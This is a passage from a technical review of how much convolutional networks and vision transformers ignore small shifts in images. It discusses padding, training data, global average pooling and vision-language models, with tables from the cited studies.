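The closest evidence comes from Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, who removed all zero padding from a VGG-16 with ImageNet weights. Position became much harder to recover from its feature maps. In the later paper, Islam and colleagues report that the correlation between the predicted and true left-to-right map fell from 0.74 to 0.38, so about half of it remained. The network had learned its weights with padding, and removing it changes more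 than the position signal.

Networks may also get position from clues other than zeros. In five-layer VGG networks trained separately for each type of padding, the same correlation was 0.41 with zeros, 0.30 with circular padding, 0.21 with mirrored pixels and 0.20 without padding. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) reports that networks trained specifically to name an object's position succeeded every time, whether the padding was zeros, mirrored pixels or repeated pixels. Replacing the zeros may therefore reduce the drift without eliminating it.

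Recent work on other sources of position bias makes borders look less dominant. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that VGG networks with global average pooling had little sensitivity to shifts apart from the bands caused by pooling, although they measured only accuracy. Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, moved one segment of a photograph around a canvas filled with the average colour, which becomes zero after normalisation. The networks, mostly transformers from the CLIP family, still matched pictures to captions better when the segment was at certain positions. Unlike convolutional networks, transformers receive each tile's position explicitly. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO saw*, reduced the bias in two transformers by changing how they encode position.

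### Padding and accuracy

Removing padding would be a poor remedy. Islam and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 images in one cell of a grid and trained ResNet-18 to recognise them whichever cell they were in. With a 13 × 13 grid, accuracy depended on both the padding and the colour of the empty cells.

| Background | Zero padding | No padding |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 81.7 | 78.8 |
| Average colour | 80.5 | 48.7 |
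| White | 79.7 | 24.9 |

The team left the background out of the normalisation, so black was exactly zero here. With padding, the background colour made little difference to accuracy, so the background test proposed above may show only a small effect. Some of the drop in accuracy without padding may come from the method, because the team stretched the shrunken feature maps back to size, which misaligns them near the edges.

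Padding also helps on real photographs. A network that labels every pixel of Cityscapes street scenes, scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions, reached 74.0 with zeros, 73.9 with mirrored pixels and 69.1 without padding. In the outermost 5% of the image, the scores were 72.6, 71.9 and 63.7. Street scenes have a fixed layout, so some of the advantage of zeros could come from the position information they provide. Mirrored pixels did better in texture recognition, where position is irrelevant. On one collection of ground textures, ResNet-50 reached 85.0% with mirrored pixels, 81.7% with zeros and 76.3% without padding.

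Full padding slows training because the feature maps grow with every layer. Kayhan and van Gemert measured 15% longer training for ResNet-50. Alsallakh and colleagues consider full padding impractical and note that zero padding is the fastest size-preserving option, with training and inference up to 50% faster than with some alternatives.

Two papers from 2025 confirm that padding with zeros can harm precision at the edge, though in tasks other than feature extraction. *Physics-based machine learning for mantle convection simulations* (2025) reports that padding with either zeros or repeated edge values caused errors at the boundary, which produced false bubbles of hot material in the simulated flow. Learning separate filters for the edges and corners remedied this. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) compares padding methods for sharpening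 low-resolution images. With every method, the network learned to compensate for the extra error near the edge, but the overall error was slightly higher with zeros, possibly because the compensation used up some of the network's capacity. The paper also cautions that, for photographs in which the framing matters, a network with better padding may need another source of information about location.

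## The view that invariance is learned from training data

Another view is that networks learn shift invariance from their training data. On this view, a network becomes invariant to the shifts in its training set, for the kinds of image that set contains, and the choice of layers, including their strides and padding, matters much less.

### Shifted digits and extra layers

Kauderer-Abrams tested this view on handwritten digits with five small networks, which had one or two convolutional layers and up to two max-pooling layers, in different orders. Kauderer-Abrams trained each network from scratch twice, once on 50,000 centred digits and once on 50,000 shifted ones. The shifted set had only a quarter as many distinct digits, because it was made from 12,500 of the centred digits, with four copies of each moved at random by one to ten pixels in each direction.

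Every network trained on shifted digits was much less sensitive to shifts than every network trained on centred ones. Even a network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on shifted digits, was less sensitive than one with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained on centred digits. Deeper networks were more invariant when trained on shifted digits, but depth made no consistent difference among networks trained on centred digits. In a further test with four convolutional layers, filters five pixels wide gave more invariance than filters three pixels wide, but again the effect was small compared with that of the training data. All five networks in the main test classified 98% to 99% of test digits correctly, so their accuracy did not reflect these differences in invariance.

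The experiment supports the claim that "architecture is secondary" only among the designs it tested. All the networks ended in a fully connected layer of 100 units, with separate weights for each position, and none averaged its maps over all positions. The comparison therefore leaves out the design that Azulay and Weiss proved to be invariant without any training. The test shifts also had the same range as the training shifts. The test digits came from the same ten classes as the training digits, so the results don't show whether the invariance extends to new objects.

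### Training in one place, testing everywhere

Biscione and Bowers, in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, distinguish two abilities that earlier work had often mixed up. A network with trained invariance recognises dogs anywhere in the frame because its training images showed dogs in every position. A network with online invariance learns a new object in one position and then recognises it in any other, as people do.

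To test for online invariance, they used the same arrangement as for their invariance metric, with small objects at the left edge of a black frame. The objects came from five datasets with ten classes each, including handwritten digits, Japanese characters, clothes and computer-rendered 3D models. They trained each network until it recognised at least 95% of the objects at this one position, then showed it the same objects all over the frame, so that only the position was new.

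They tested seven networks: AlexNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 (in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers), VGG16 with and without batch normalisation, and two modified versions of VGG16, one with Zhang's anti-aliasing and the other with Kayhan and van Gemert's full padding. Each network started from either random or ImageNet-trained weights.

Most networks that started from random weights recognised the objects only near the training position. AlexNet and the VGG16 without batch normalisation performed at chance level over the frame as a whole. The two modified versions of VGG16 did slightly better than the ordinary one on some collections. DenseNet-121 was the only network that reached high accuracy on most collections without ImageNet training, and Biscione and Bowers are not certain why. In every case, ImageNet training raised accuracy at the new positions, although ImageNet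 photographs look very different from white characters on black.

ResNet-50 also failed when it started from random weights, although it averages its last feature maps over all positions. Its accuracy map showed a checkerboard pattern, which suggests that strides were the cause. But VGG16 has the same total stride of 32 pixels, and it reached about 98% from random weights once Biscione and Bowers added the same averaging. They do not explain the difference. It may come from the type of subsampling, since VGG16 uses only max pooling and ResNet-50 mostly uses strided convolutions.

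### Learning invariance from simple pictures, and losing it

Biscione and Bowers suspected that the networks had learned invariance from the random crops used in ImageNet training, which put the same object at many positions. If so, networks should also be able to learn it from much simpler images. The researchers trained AlexNet, ResNet-50 and both standard versions of VGG16 on one of the five collections, with the objects placed at random all over the frame. They then trained the networks on another collection with the objects only at the left edge, and tested them with objects at all positions.

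Most combinations did far better than chance, but the order of training mattered. Networks that began with a complex collection, such as the 3D models, kept their invariance when they later learned simple objects. Networks that began with the simplest collection, which had one picture per class, did poorly on everything else. Further training on the same objects could also reduce invariance. When networks that had learned the 3D models all over the frame with at least 95% accuracy were trained on them again at the left edge only, their accuracy over the whole frame fell to 79.56%.

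The likely cause is catastrophic interference, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. To check this, Biscione and Bowers measured the feature vectors of the second-to-last layer with their invariance metric, which is 1 for a perfectly invariant network.

- Before any training, the metric was below 0.2 in almost all cases.
- After training on objects all over the frame, it was close to 1 for those objects and 0.83 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, for collections that the network had never processed.
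- After further training at a single position, it dropped again.

A value of 0.83 means that a shift changes the feature vector about a sixth as much as swapping the object would. ImageNet training also raised the metric a great deal, though less than training on simple objects placed all over the frame, probably because ImageNet crops produce shifts only as a side effect. The drop in the last step matters to people who reuse pre-trained networks. A network with frozen weights keeps its invariance, but further training on centred product photographs, for example, could remove part of it.

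### Letters confined to part of the frame

VGG16 trained on ImageNet and then on handwritten letters at one position recognised 84% of the letters across the frame. Without the ImageNet training, it recognised 5%, close to the 3.8% expected by chance.

Biscione and Bowers tested whether the ImageNet network did better simply because its training images had objects in every part of the frame. They divided the frame into nine areas and trained a network on 18 letters, two per area, so that each letter appeared only in its own area. The network learned to recognise letters only in those areas, and when it later learned digits at one position, it did not recognise them elsewhere.

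In three other experiments, they treated the upper-right quarter of the frame differently from the rest.

| Training pictures | Result |
|---|---|
| All letters in three quarters of the frame, nothing in the upper right | Partial recognition in the upper right; complete for a few letters, such as E and Z |
| A to S in three quarters of the frame, T to Z only in the upper right | Letters recognised only where they had appeared in training |
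| Some letters everywhere (1, 10, 20 or 25 of them), the rest only in the upper right | The confined letters never recognised elsewhere |

Invariance partly spread to the empty quarter because position gave no information about which letter was shown. When certain letters appeared only in the upper right, position was a useful clue, and the network used it, as Kayhan and van Gemert's networks did when red and green blocks appeared at different heights. Even when 25 letters moved freely, the network did not become invariant to the position of the last one, because ruling out that letter in the rest of the frame never increased the training loss.

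All of these experiments used VGG16, whose first fully connected layer has separate weights for each position and can easily store a rule such as "T only in the upper right". ResNet-50 averages over positions, which leaves it fewer ways to store such a rule, so the requirement that every object move over the whole frame may not apply to it.

### One-pixel shifts

Azulay and Weiss reached a more pessimistic conclusion about training. They took 1,000 ImageNet test photographs, changed each by a single pixel and checked whether the network's category changed. They used four protocols:

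- **Crop.** Cut a random square from the photograph, resize it to the network's input size, then repeat with the square moved diagonally by one pixel.
- **Black embedding.** Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at random on a black image, then move it by one pixel.
- **Filled embedding.** Do the same, but fill the black area with colours spread from the neighbouring pixels.
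- **Rescaling.** Keep the small photograph in place, but enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

People can't see the difference between the two pictures in any of the protocols. The table shows how often, in percent, the category changed for networks from two software packages.

| Network | Package | Crop | Black embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2 | 18 |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6.1 | 20 |
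| DenseNet-121 | PyTorch | 6.8 | 19 |
| VGG16 | Keras | 5 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14 | 29 |

The highest rates were close to 30%. Every photograph received the same kind of change, so these rates do not come from a search for worst cases. The two versions of ResNet-50 differ from each other far more than the three PyTorch networks do. This fits the view that training matters, because the two versions were trained separately, but their implementations also differ slightly.

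### Photographers and typical images

Random crops give a network many shifted copies of each training image, so Azulay and Weiss asked why it doesn't learn to ignore a shift of one pixel. They answered that a network can reach zero training error by being invariant only for its training images, and nothing in training rewards invariance for other images. They call a system partially invariant if it ignores shifts only for patterns similar to its training examples, and fully invariant if it ignores them for any pattern.

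Partial invariance would cover few situations if the training pictures were all alike, and in some respects they are. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. A statistical test on all the ImageNet categories showed that this bias is widespread.

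If networks are only partially invariant, they should be more stable on images that resemble the training set. Azulay and Weiss tested this first by varying the size of the embedded photograph. When the photograph was around 220 pixels, close to the usual input size, a one-pixel change altered the predicted category about 10% of the time. At around 100 pixels, the rate was about 30% for the newer networks.

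They then measured typicality directly. For each test image, they found the ten most similar training images, comparing feature vectors from ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, and averaged the similarities. A close-up of a dog's face scores high, while the same dog at a distance among other objects scores low. With the crop protocol, the predicted category almost never changed for the most typical images, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones. The results were similar for all three networks tested, which had different designs but the same training set.

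This pattern has two other possible explanations. The first is that networks are less certain about unusual images, so the leading category may be only slightly ahead of the next one, and a small change in the features can reverse their order. Azulay and Weiss partly address this by also measuring the change in the leading category's probability, which showed the same dependence on typicality. They also found that a network's confidence predicts the stability of other networks, but less well than typicality does. The second is object size. With a total stride of 32 pixels, a photograph 224 pixels wide covers seven cells of ResNet-50's last feature map, and one 100 pixels wide covers about three. An average over fewer cells depends more on how the object lines up with the sampling grid. Atypical photographs often show small, distant objects, so size may also explain part of the typicality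 effect.

Azulay and Weiss also trained three ResNet-50 networks on the small images of CIFAR-10: one on unaltered images, one on images shrunk and shifted on a black background, and one on images enlarged and cropped. Altering the training images mostly improved stability for test images altered in the same way. They found no evidence that the networks had learned to ignore shifts in general.

*SEIS* (2026) also found that training improves invariance but leaves much of the problem in place. It measured invariance and equivariance in a ResNet-based network that labels every pixel of a photograph. Training on pictures altered by affine transformations, which include shifts, rotations and changes of scale, raised the invariance score at the network's narrowest point from about 0.09 to about 0.18.

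### Does learned invariance transfer?

Both research teams agree that the architecture of common networks does not make them invariant and that training helps. They disagree about which images the learned invariance extends to. Biscione and Bowers report that invariance learned from photographs transfers to letters and digits. Azulay and Weiss find that it is limited to images similar to the training images, and letters on a black background are very different from ImageNet images.

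Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, gave further evidence that learned invariance transfers to new objects. They trained networks on shifted renderings of 3D objects from ten categories and tested them on ten new categories and on photographs of real objects. As few as 50 training objects were enough for strong invariance on new categories. A network that judged whether two pictures showed the same object was more than 90% accurate under shifts, even for new categories, and about four percentage points less accurate on the photographs.

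Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Biscione and Bowers tested whether a network still picks the right object out of ten, or the right letter out of 26, after a shift that may cross the whole frame. These classes are far apart, so a feature vector can change by a sixth of the distance to another object and still be closest to the right class. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a change of that size can easily switch the prediction from one breed of terrier to another. Azulay and Weiss counted every change in the predicted category, even from one wrong answer to another.

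The sizes of the shifts also differ in a way that favours Biscione and Bowers. They computed their invariance metric only at even horizontal shifts (10, 20, 30 pixels and so on), leaving out the odd shifts, which already break invariance at the first stride of 2. Their accuracy tests did include odd shifts, since objects appeared at random positions, and with 84% accuracy on letters, the network misclassified about one in six.

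Finally, for their accuracy tests, Biscione and Bowers trained the networks further on the new objects at the right size, whereas Azulay and Weiss showed small embedded photographs to networks without further training. This difference can't explain everything, because the invariance metric also rose after ImageNet training alone.

The two findings are largely compatible. Training on objects that appear in different positions teaches a network to recognise them roughly anywhere, and this ability carries over to new objects. It does not remove the small jumps from one pixel to the next, which are largest for unusual images. In Lee and colleagues' heatmaps, training would mainly reduce the drift across the frame and leave much of the grid in place. The remaining disagreement is whether the ability transfers as strongly to unusual objects as to typical ones. Computing the invariance metric at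 every pixel for objects of varying typicality would show this without new training.

Architecture may also affect how easily a network learns an invariance. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports that plain transformers, which have no built-in shift invariance, learn to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of scale from a limited number of altered training images. They learn less efficiently to ignore transformations that distort angles. Training data alone therefore don't determine the result, even in a network with few built-in assumptions about images.

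### Larger training sets and newer networks

If invariance comes from data, networks trained on billions of pictures should have more of it. Some researchers have argued that robustness will come from the size of the dataset. Shifman and Weiss tested this on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned pictures, and on DINOv2. They used the same retrieval test as for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, and also counted the photographs for which no one-pixel shift changed the retrieved picture. The table gives the results in percent.

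| Network | Same retrieved picture, random one-pixel shift | Same retrieved picture, every one-pixel shift | Same category, random one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 71.0 | 37.2 | not reported |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 46.3 | 94.5 |
| OpenCLIP | 82.0 | 57.0 | 94.4 |
| DINOv2 | 84.8 | 62.4 | 97.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 86.3 | 65.6 | 97.9 |

For about 40% of photographs, at least one single-pixel shift changes the picture that OpenCLIP or DINOv2 retrieves. Both are much more stable than the plain transformer, which was trained only on ImageNet, so more data may well help. But ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network also trained only on ImageNet, is more stable than either. The networks also differ in size and training method, so the table can't separate the effect of data from that of architecture. ResNet-50's category changed in 5.5% of cases, close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss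 measured with their crop protocol.

Transformers also have a subsampling problem. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) points out that cutting an image into tiles is the same as applying a convolution whose stride equals the width of a tile. A shift by one pixel changes the content of every tile. The paper tested XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers, under random circular shifts. The predicted category stayed the same in 83.7% of cases for the smallest version and 91.4% for a larger one. Under the worst shift of up to six pixels for each image, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9% for the smallest version and from 82.0% to 70.9% for the larger one.

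Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, tested DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 on tasks that need an output for each part of an image. Ercan ran each image four times, moving the tile grid by half a tile horizontally, vertically or both, and averaged the aligned outputs. If the grid's position did not matter, averaging would not change the results. On ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes, it raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 43.77 to 45.16 for DINOv2 and from 48.82 to 49.58 for DINOv3. It also improved the matching of points between two pictures by 3.75 percentage points for DINOv2 and 0.96 for DINOv3. The newer network therefore seems less sensitive to the grid. However, averaging any four shifted copies also helps, and in a test on street scenes ordinary pixel shifts gave about half the improvement.

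Large shifts can matter less than small ones for a classifier trained on many examples. When Pawlowsky and colleagues rolled images around the frame and labelled each region with a linear classifier on DINOv2's features, the overlap score fell only from 0.762 to 0.760. They expect a classifier with enough training data to learn to ignore the position signal in the features, but they expect problems when data are scarce. This differs from the learning Biscione and Bowers studied, because the network's features stay the same and only the classifier learns to disregard position.

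### Models that answer questions about pictures

Many recent tests concern vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, applied circular sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels. The table gives the percentage of shifted pictures for which the answer changed, and the percentage of original pictures for which at least one shift changed it.

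| Model | Shifted pictures with a new answer | Pictures affected at least once |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 | 11 |
| InternVL | 5 | 14 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 19 |

The two commercial models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, were no more stable than the small open ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested them on only 560 pictures, and a commercial service may give different answers to identical requests, which would make the models seem less stable than they are. Both models are also several generations old, so these rates may not hold for current systems.

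Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found similar rates for the newer Qwen3-VL-2B. Shifts changed 6.2% of its answers, and 16.8% of pictures had at least one changed answer. Because 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became correct, overall accuracy hardly changed, and measuring only accuracy would have missed almost all of the instability.

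Wani and colleagues also compared the model's internal vectors for the original and the shifted picture, taken just before it began its answer. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.99, partly because the question, which also shapes the vector, was the same both times. Even so, about one answer in sixteen changed.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Wani and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but at least as sensitive to changes in the image. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' test, the larger Qwen2.5-VL was more stable than the smaller one. Larger networks that only classify images have also usually been more stable than smaller ones. The language part of vision-language models may explain some of the difference, since it can turn a small change in the image's features into a different word.

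## Whether the final layers remove or preserve position

Training can teach a network to ignore many shifts, but it is less clear which layers are responsible. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues call the fully connected layers the primary source of sensitivity to position, but Myburgh and colleagues found that these layers reduce the sensitivity more than the convolutional layers before them. When choosing a layer for feature vectors, it is better to average the last feature maps and drop the fully connected layers if the first team is right, and to keep those layers if the second is.

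### Four versions of VGG-16

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues froze the pre-trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 and trained new final layers on 60,000 pictures from 160 ImageNet categories. They tested four versions on 10,000 other pictures, shifted by up to 50 pixels in each direction. The paper describes one version, Base, as the original VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers. But Base has 5,243,040 trainable weights, exactly the number in a single layer that maps the flattened last feature maps (8 × 8 × 512 = 32,768 numbers) to 160 scores. The input to the final layer in the other versions can also be worked out from their weight counts.

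| Version | Input to the final layer | Average accuracy over all shifts | Average loss from shifting | Accuracy without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Unrolled last maps (32,768 numbers) | 64.0 | 9 | 73 |
| Final | One average per map in the last block (512) | 66.4 | 6 | 72 |
| Multi | Averages from all five blocks (1,472) | 63.6 | 5 | 69 |
| Flat | Unrolled last maps and averages from all five blocks (34,240) | 67 | 9 | 76 |

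All values are in percent or percentage points. The loss is the accuracy on unshifted pictures minus the accuracy on shifted ones, so the last column is the sum of the two before it. The abstract pairs an accuracy of 66.4% with a loss of 0.05, but the accuracy is Final's and the loss is Multi's. Multi has the smaller loss but also the lowest accuracy on unshifted pictures.

The clearest comparison is between Base and Final, which use the same feature maps. Averaging those maps cut the loss from 9 points to 6 and barely changed accuracy on unshifted pictures. The position-specific weights therefore explain about a third of the loss on photographs, so it is hard to call them the primary source. That claim fits the handwritten digits much better, since averaging removed nearly all of their loss.

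Some of the remaining 6 points would probably affect any network, because filling the gap with copies of the picture amounts to a circular shift, which can cut an object in two. The 8 × 8 maps imply pictures 256 pixels wide, so a shift of 50 pixels moves almost a fifth of the picture to the opposite side.

Flat has the same averages as Multi but loses as much as Base. Giving the final layer these position-independent averages did not help while it could still use the position-specific values.

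Base also provides little evidence about what the fully connected layers of an ordinary VGG-16 can learn. It has one such layer, with 32,768 weights but only 375 training pictures per category, and the paper does not mention shifting those pictures. The three fully connected layers of the original VGG-16 were trained on more than a million randomly cropped photographs.

Averaging also has a drawback. When Alabau-Bosque and colleagues rotated the pictures by up to 20 degrees, Base and Flat were the most stable versions, with accuracy above 62%, and Multi was the least accurate. They suggest that the layout of the features, which averaging discards, helps with rotation.

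### Sensitivity before and after the fully connected layers

Myburgh and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each had three convolutional layers with 2 × 2 max pooling, a fully connected layer of 500 units and an output layer with ten category scores. They tried filters three, four and five pixels wide, with padding that kept the last feature maps at 5 × 5. They shifted pictures by up to ten pixels in each direction and measured the cosine similarity between the last feature maps of the original and shifted pictures, and between their ten scores.

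On both datasets, the similarity rose more in the fully connected layers than Myburgh and colleagues had expected. The last feature maps of a shifted digit still showed the shift, so the later layers had to compensate for it. They concluded that the fully connected layers are responsible for most of the invariance, and suspected that MNIST was so easy that these layers could memorise the variations.

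The vectors' different lengths weaken this comparison. The last maps contain 30 × 25 = 750 numbers for MNIST and 150 × 25 = 3,750 for CIFAR-10, while the output has ten, and cosine similarity tends to be higher for shorter vectors. The comparison also does not correct for the similarity between different objects, so part of the rise could occur because the output distinguishes less between pictures in general.

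In a second experiment, the networks had no padding, so wider filters produced smaller maps. On MNIST, the last maps were 3 × 3, 2 × 2 and 1 × 1 for filters three, four and five pixels wide. The network with 1 × 1 maps was much less sensitive to shifts than the other two. Myburgh and colleagues reason that nothing can move within a single pixel, so the convolutional layers have to handle the shift. On CIFAR-10, where the smallest maps were 2 × 2, map size had little or no effect on sensitivity to shifts.

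The gain thus comes from a single design on an easy task. That design also had the widest filters, which had already made the output less sensitive on MNIST when all the maps were the same size. Still, the result is closer to Alabau-Bosque and colleagues' view than the team's conclusion suggests, because a fully connected layer on 1 × 1 maps has only one weight per map and so cannot weight positions differently.

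### Why both findings can hold

Myburgh and colleagues compared the output of the fully connected layers with the feature maps those layers take in. The maps move with the object, which by itself lowers the similarity between the maps before and after a shift. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues instead compared a fully connected layer with an average over the same maps. A fully connected layer can easily be less sensitive to shifts than the maps but more sensitive than their average.

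An earlier paper by the same three researchers as Myburgh's study, *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Mouton, Myburgh and Davel, 2021), separates the two effects. Signal movement is how far a shift moves the output, and signal similarity is how much of the output's content survives the shift. A network without strides preserves the content perfectly but lets it move as far as the object. Strides reduce the movement but can damage the content.

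Mouton and colleagues measured how shifts affect the output of networks that end in fully connected layers. On MNIST, with shifts of up to ten pixels, the average output similarity was only 0.248 without strides, 0.383 with a total stride of 4, and 0.447 with a total stride of 8. Subsampling made these networks less sensitive to shifts, although it breaks exact invariance. On CIFAR-10, it helped only when the pooling windows were wide enough. A total stride of 8 raised the similarity from 0.618 to 0.791 with 5 × 5 windows, but lowered it from 0.630 to 0.610 with 2 × 2 windows. They explain this by local homogeneity, arguing that skipping values does little harm if neighbouring values are alike, and that wide windows make them more alike.

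Two changes removed all or nearly all of the effect of movement. Adding global average pooling to the CIFAR-10 network without strides made its predictions exactly invariant to shifts within the frame. The MNIST networks kept their fully connected layers, and after training on digits shifted by up to eight pixels, their lowest average similarity was 0.97. Fully connected layers can therefore learn to cancel shifts almost completely, but only if the training images contain those shifts.

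A small calculation shows why such learning has limits. Take the seven-place feature map from the first section, 0 1 2 0 0 0 0, and its copy two places further right. Suppose a fully connected layer trains only on these two maps and must output 3 for both. The table shows three sets of weights that do this, with their outputs for the pattern 1 2 and for a new pattern, 1 1, at each of the six possible positions.

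| Weights | Outputs for the pattern 1 2 | Outputs for the pattern 1 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 3, 7, 3, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 4, 3, 0, 0 |
| 3, 0, 1.5, 0.75, 1.13, 0.94, 1.03 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.88, 2.06, 1.97 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |

The weights in the top row work only at the two training positions. Those in the middle row give a constant output for the pattern 1 2 at every position, but their output for the pattern 1 1 changes with position. If training requires a constant output for each pattern at every position, the weights must all be equal, so the layer computes a sum over all positions. Global average pooling uses equal weights by design. A real layer has millions of weights, so its training pictures may not force it to treat all positions alike. This is one way the partial invariance that Azulay and Weiss describe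 can arise.

An experiment with VGG16 fits this account. *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation* (2020) describes training the network to sort 24 rendered objects, each 40 pixels wide, into two groups. The objects appeared at only one position in training and up to 160 pixels away in the test. With global average pooling, the network recognised every object at every tested position, with or without pre-training on ImageNet. Without the pooling, it generalised well only after pre-training on ImageNet, and even then its accuracy fell from about 100% to about 85% as the objects moved farther from the training position.

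Physicists face the same choice when they apply convolutional networks to lattice field theory, which describes physical fields by their values on a grid. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) also traces the loss of shift invariance to unrolling the feature maps. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) recommends global pooling for systems whose properties do not depend on position. Pooling also lets one network process grids of different sizes.

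### Position after global average pooling

Averaging each map removes all trace of position only if the maps move exactly with the object, which strides and borders prevent. Islam and colleagues showed that position can survive averaging by placing a CIFAR-10 picture in one cell of a black grid and training ResNet-18 to identify the cell. The last convolutional layer produced one map per cell, and the average of each map was the score for that cell. They reported perfect accuracy for all three kinds of padding on grids of up to 49 cells.

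Averaging over a map discards where in the map a response occurred but keeps which map responded. A network can therefore record position by making one map active when the object is on the left and another when it is on the right. In a network without strides, only border effects could produce such maps. The border is probably the source here too. If the CIFAR-10 pictures kept their original width of 32 pixels, neighbouring cells were exactly one total stride of ResNet-18 apart, so the object was always aligned with the sampling grid in the same way and the strides alone could not make the responses differ between cells.

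Islam and colleagues tested whether the order of the maps carries the position by building a second network that randomly shuffled the averages before a final linear layer. The table gives the percentage accuracy of both networks, with zero padding, at identifying the cell and the object.

| Task | 3 × 3 grid | 5 × 5 grid | 7 × 7 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell, original order | 100 | 100 | 100 |
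| Cell, shuffled | 78.8 | 37.8 | 21.4 |
| Object, original order | 82.6 | 82.4 | 82.1 |
| Object, shuffled | 73.6 | 72.2 | 69.9 |

Islam and colleagues conclude that the order of the averages encodes position, while the object's category depends much less on that order. The contrast on the larger grids is partly due to difficulty, though, because the number of cells rises from 9 to 49 while there are always ten kinds of object. On the smallest grid, where the two tasks have almost the same number of possible answers, the shuffled network was more accurate for cells than for objects. Shuffling still reduced accuracy more for cells (21 points) than for objects (9 points).

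These networks had been trained specifically to find position. Islam and colleagues also froze a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and trained only a small new layer on top. This layer could also recover position after global average pooling, and shuffling again removed much of that ability. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that classifiers could tell left from right almost perfectly from ResNet-50's category scores, even though the network computes those scores from averaged maps.

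A network may not use the position information in its feature vectors. Islam and colleagues tested whether DeepLabv3, a network based on ResNet-50 that labels every pixel of a street scene, relies on it. They ranked its 2,048 channels (feature maps) by how much their averages changed when the picture was mirrored, and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 74.0% to 71.9% without the top 100 channels and to 64.7% without the top 500. Removing the same numbers of random channels reduced it to 73.4% and 70.5%. Mirroring also changes the direction of slanted edges, so the ranking may include channels that respond to direction and not position. Islam and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking with mirrored filters and found a similar pattern. Labelling street scenes benefits from position, so the result may not carry over to networks that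 only name an object.

Training can also reduce the position information that remains after averaging. Islam and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the averaged vectors of two crops of the same picture. On CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 categories, ResNet-18 then predicted the same category 85.6% of the time after random shifts of up to eight pixels, up from 70.1%, with no change in accuracy. On ImageNet, the figure rose only from 89.5% to 90.2%. Islam and colleagues suggest that networks trained on large photographs already learn some invariance from the data, leaving less for the penalty to improve.

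### The checkerboard in ResNet-50

Global average pooling did not make ResNet-50 invariant to translation when Biscione and Bowers trained it from random weights in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*. Its accuracy varied in a checkerboard pattern across the frame. VGG16 with the same pooling and total stride reached 98% both with and without batch normalisation, so batch normalisation alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

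The type of subsampling is a more likely cause. VGG16's max pooling chooses the value it keeps by comparing all four positions in a block, whereas ResNet-50's strided convolutions never compute the responses they skip. According to Mouton and colleagues, skipping responses is harmless only if neighbouring responses are similar. In the last feature maps that Azulay and Weiss examined, responses were blurred in VGG16 and sharper in ResNet-50, which supports this explanation.

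Replacing the strided convolutions of ResNet-50 with ordinary convolutions followed by max pooling would directly test whether the strides cause the checkerboard. Biscione and Bowers's existing data allow an easier check. Of the horizontal shifts at which they measured their invariance metric, only 160 pixels is a multiple of 32. If the strides cause the checkerboard, the metric for the untrained ResNet-50 should be close to 1 at that shift.

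### Stability by depth and the order of fc6, fc7 and fc8

Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on intermediate layers and found that a one-pixel shift changed the predicted category more often at deeper layers. The average change in the probability of the top category also grew with depth.

Lee and colleagues measured a higher similarity in AlexNet's fc7 and fc8 than in fc6, which seems to contradict this, but the two studies cover different parts of a network. Each stride in the convolutional part can add new instability. All of AlexNet's strides come before fc6, and from there on each layer only recombines values from the whole image. Training on random crops can then make these layers reduce the effect of a shift, as in the MNIST networks of Mouton and colleagues.

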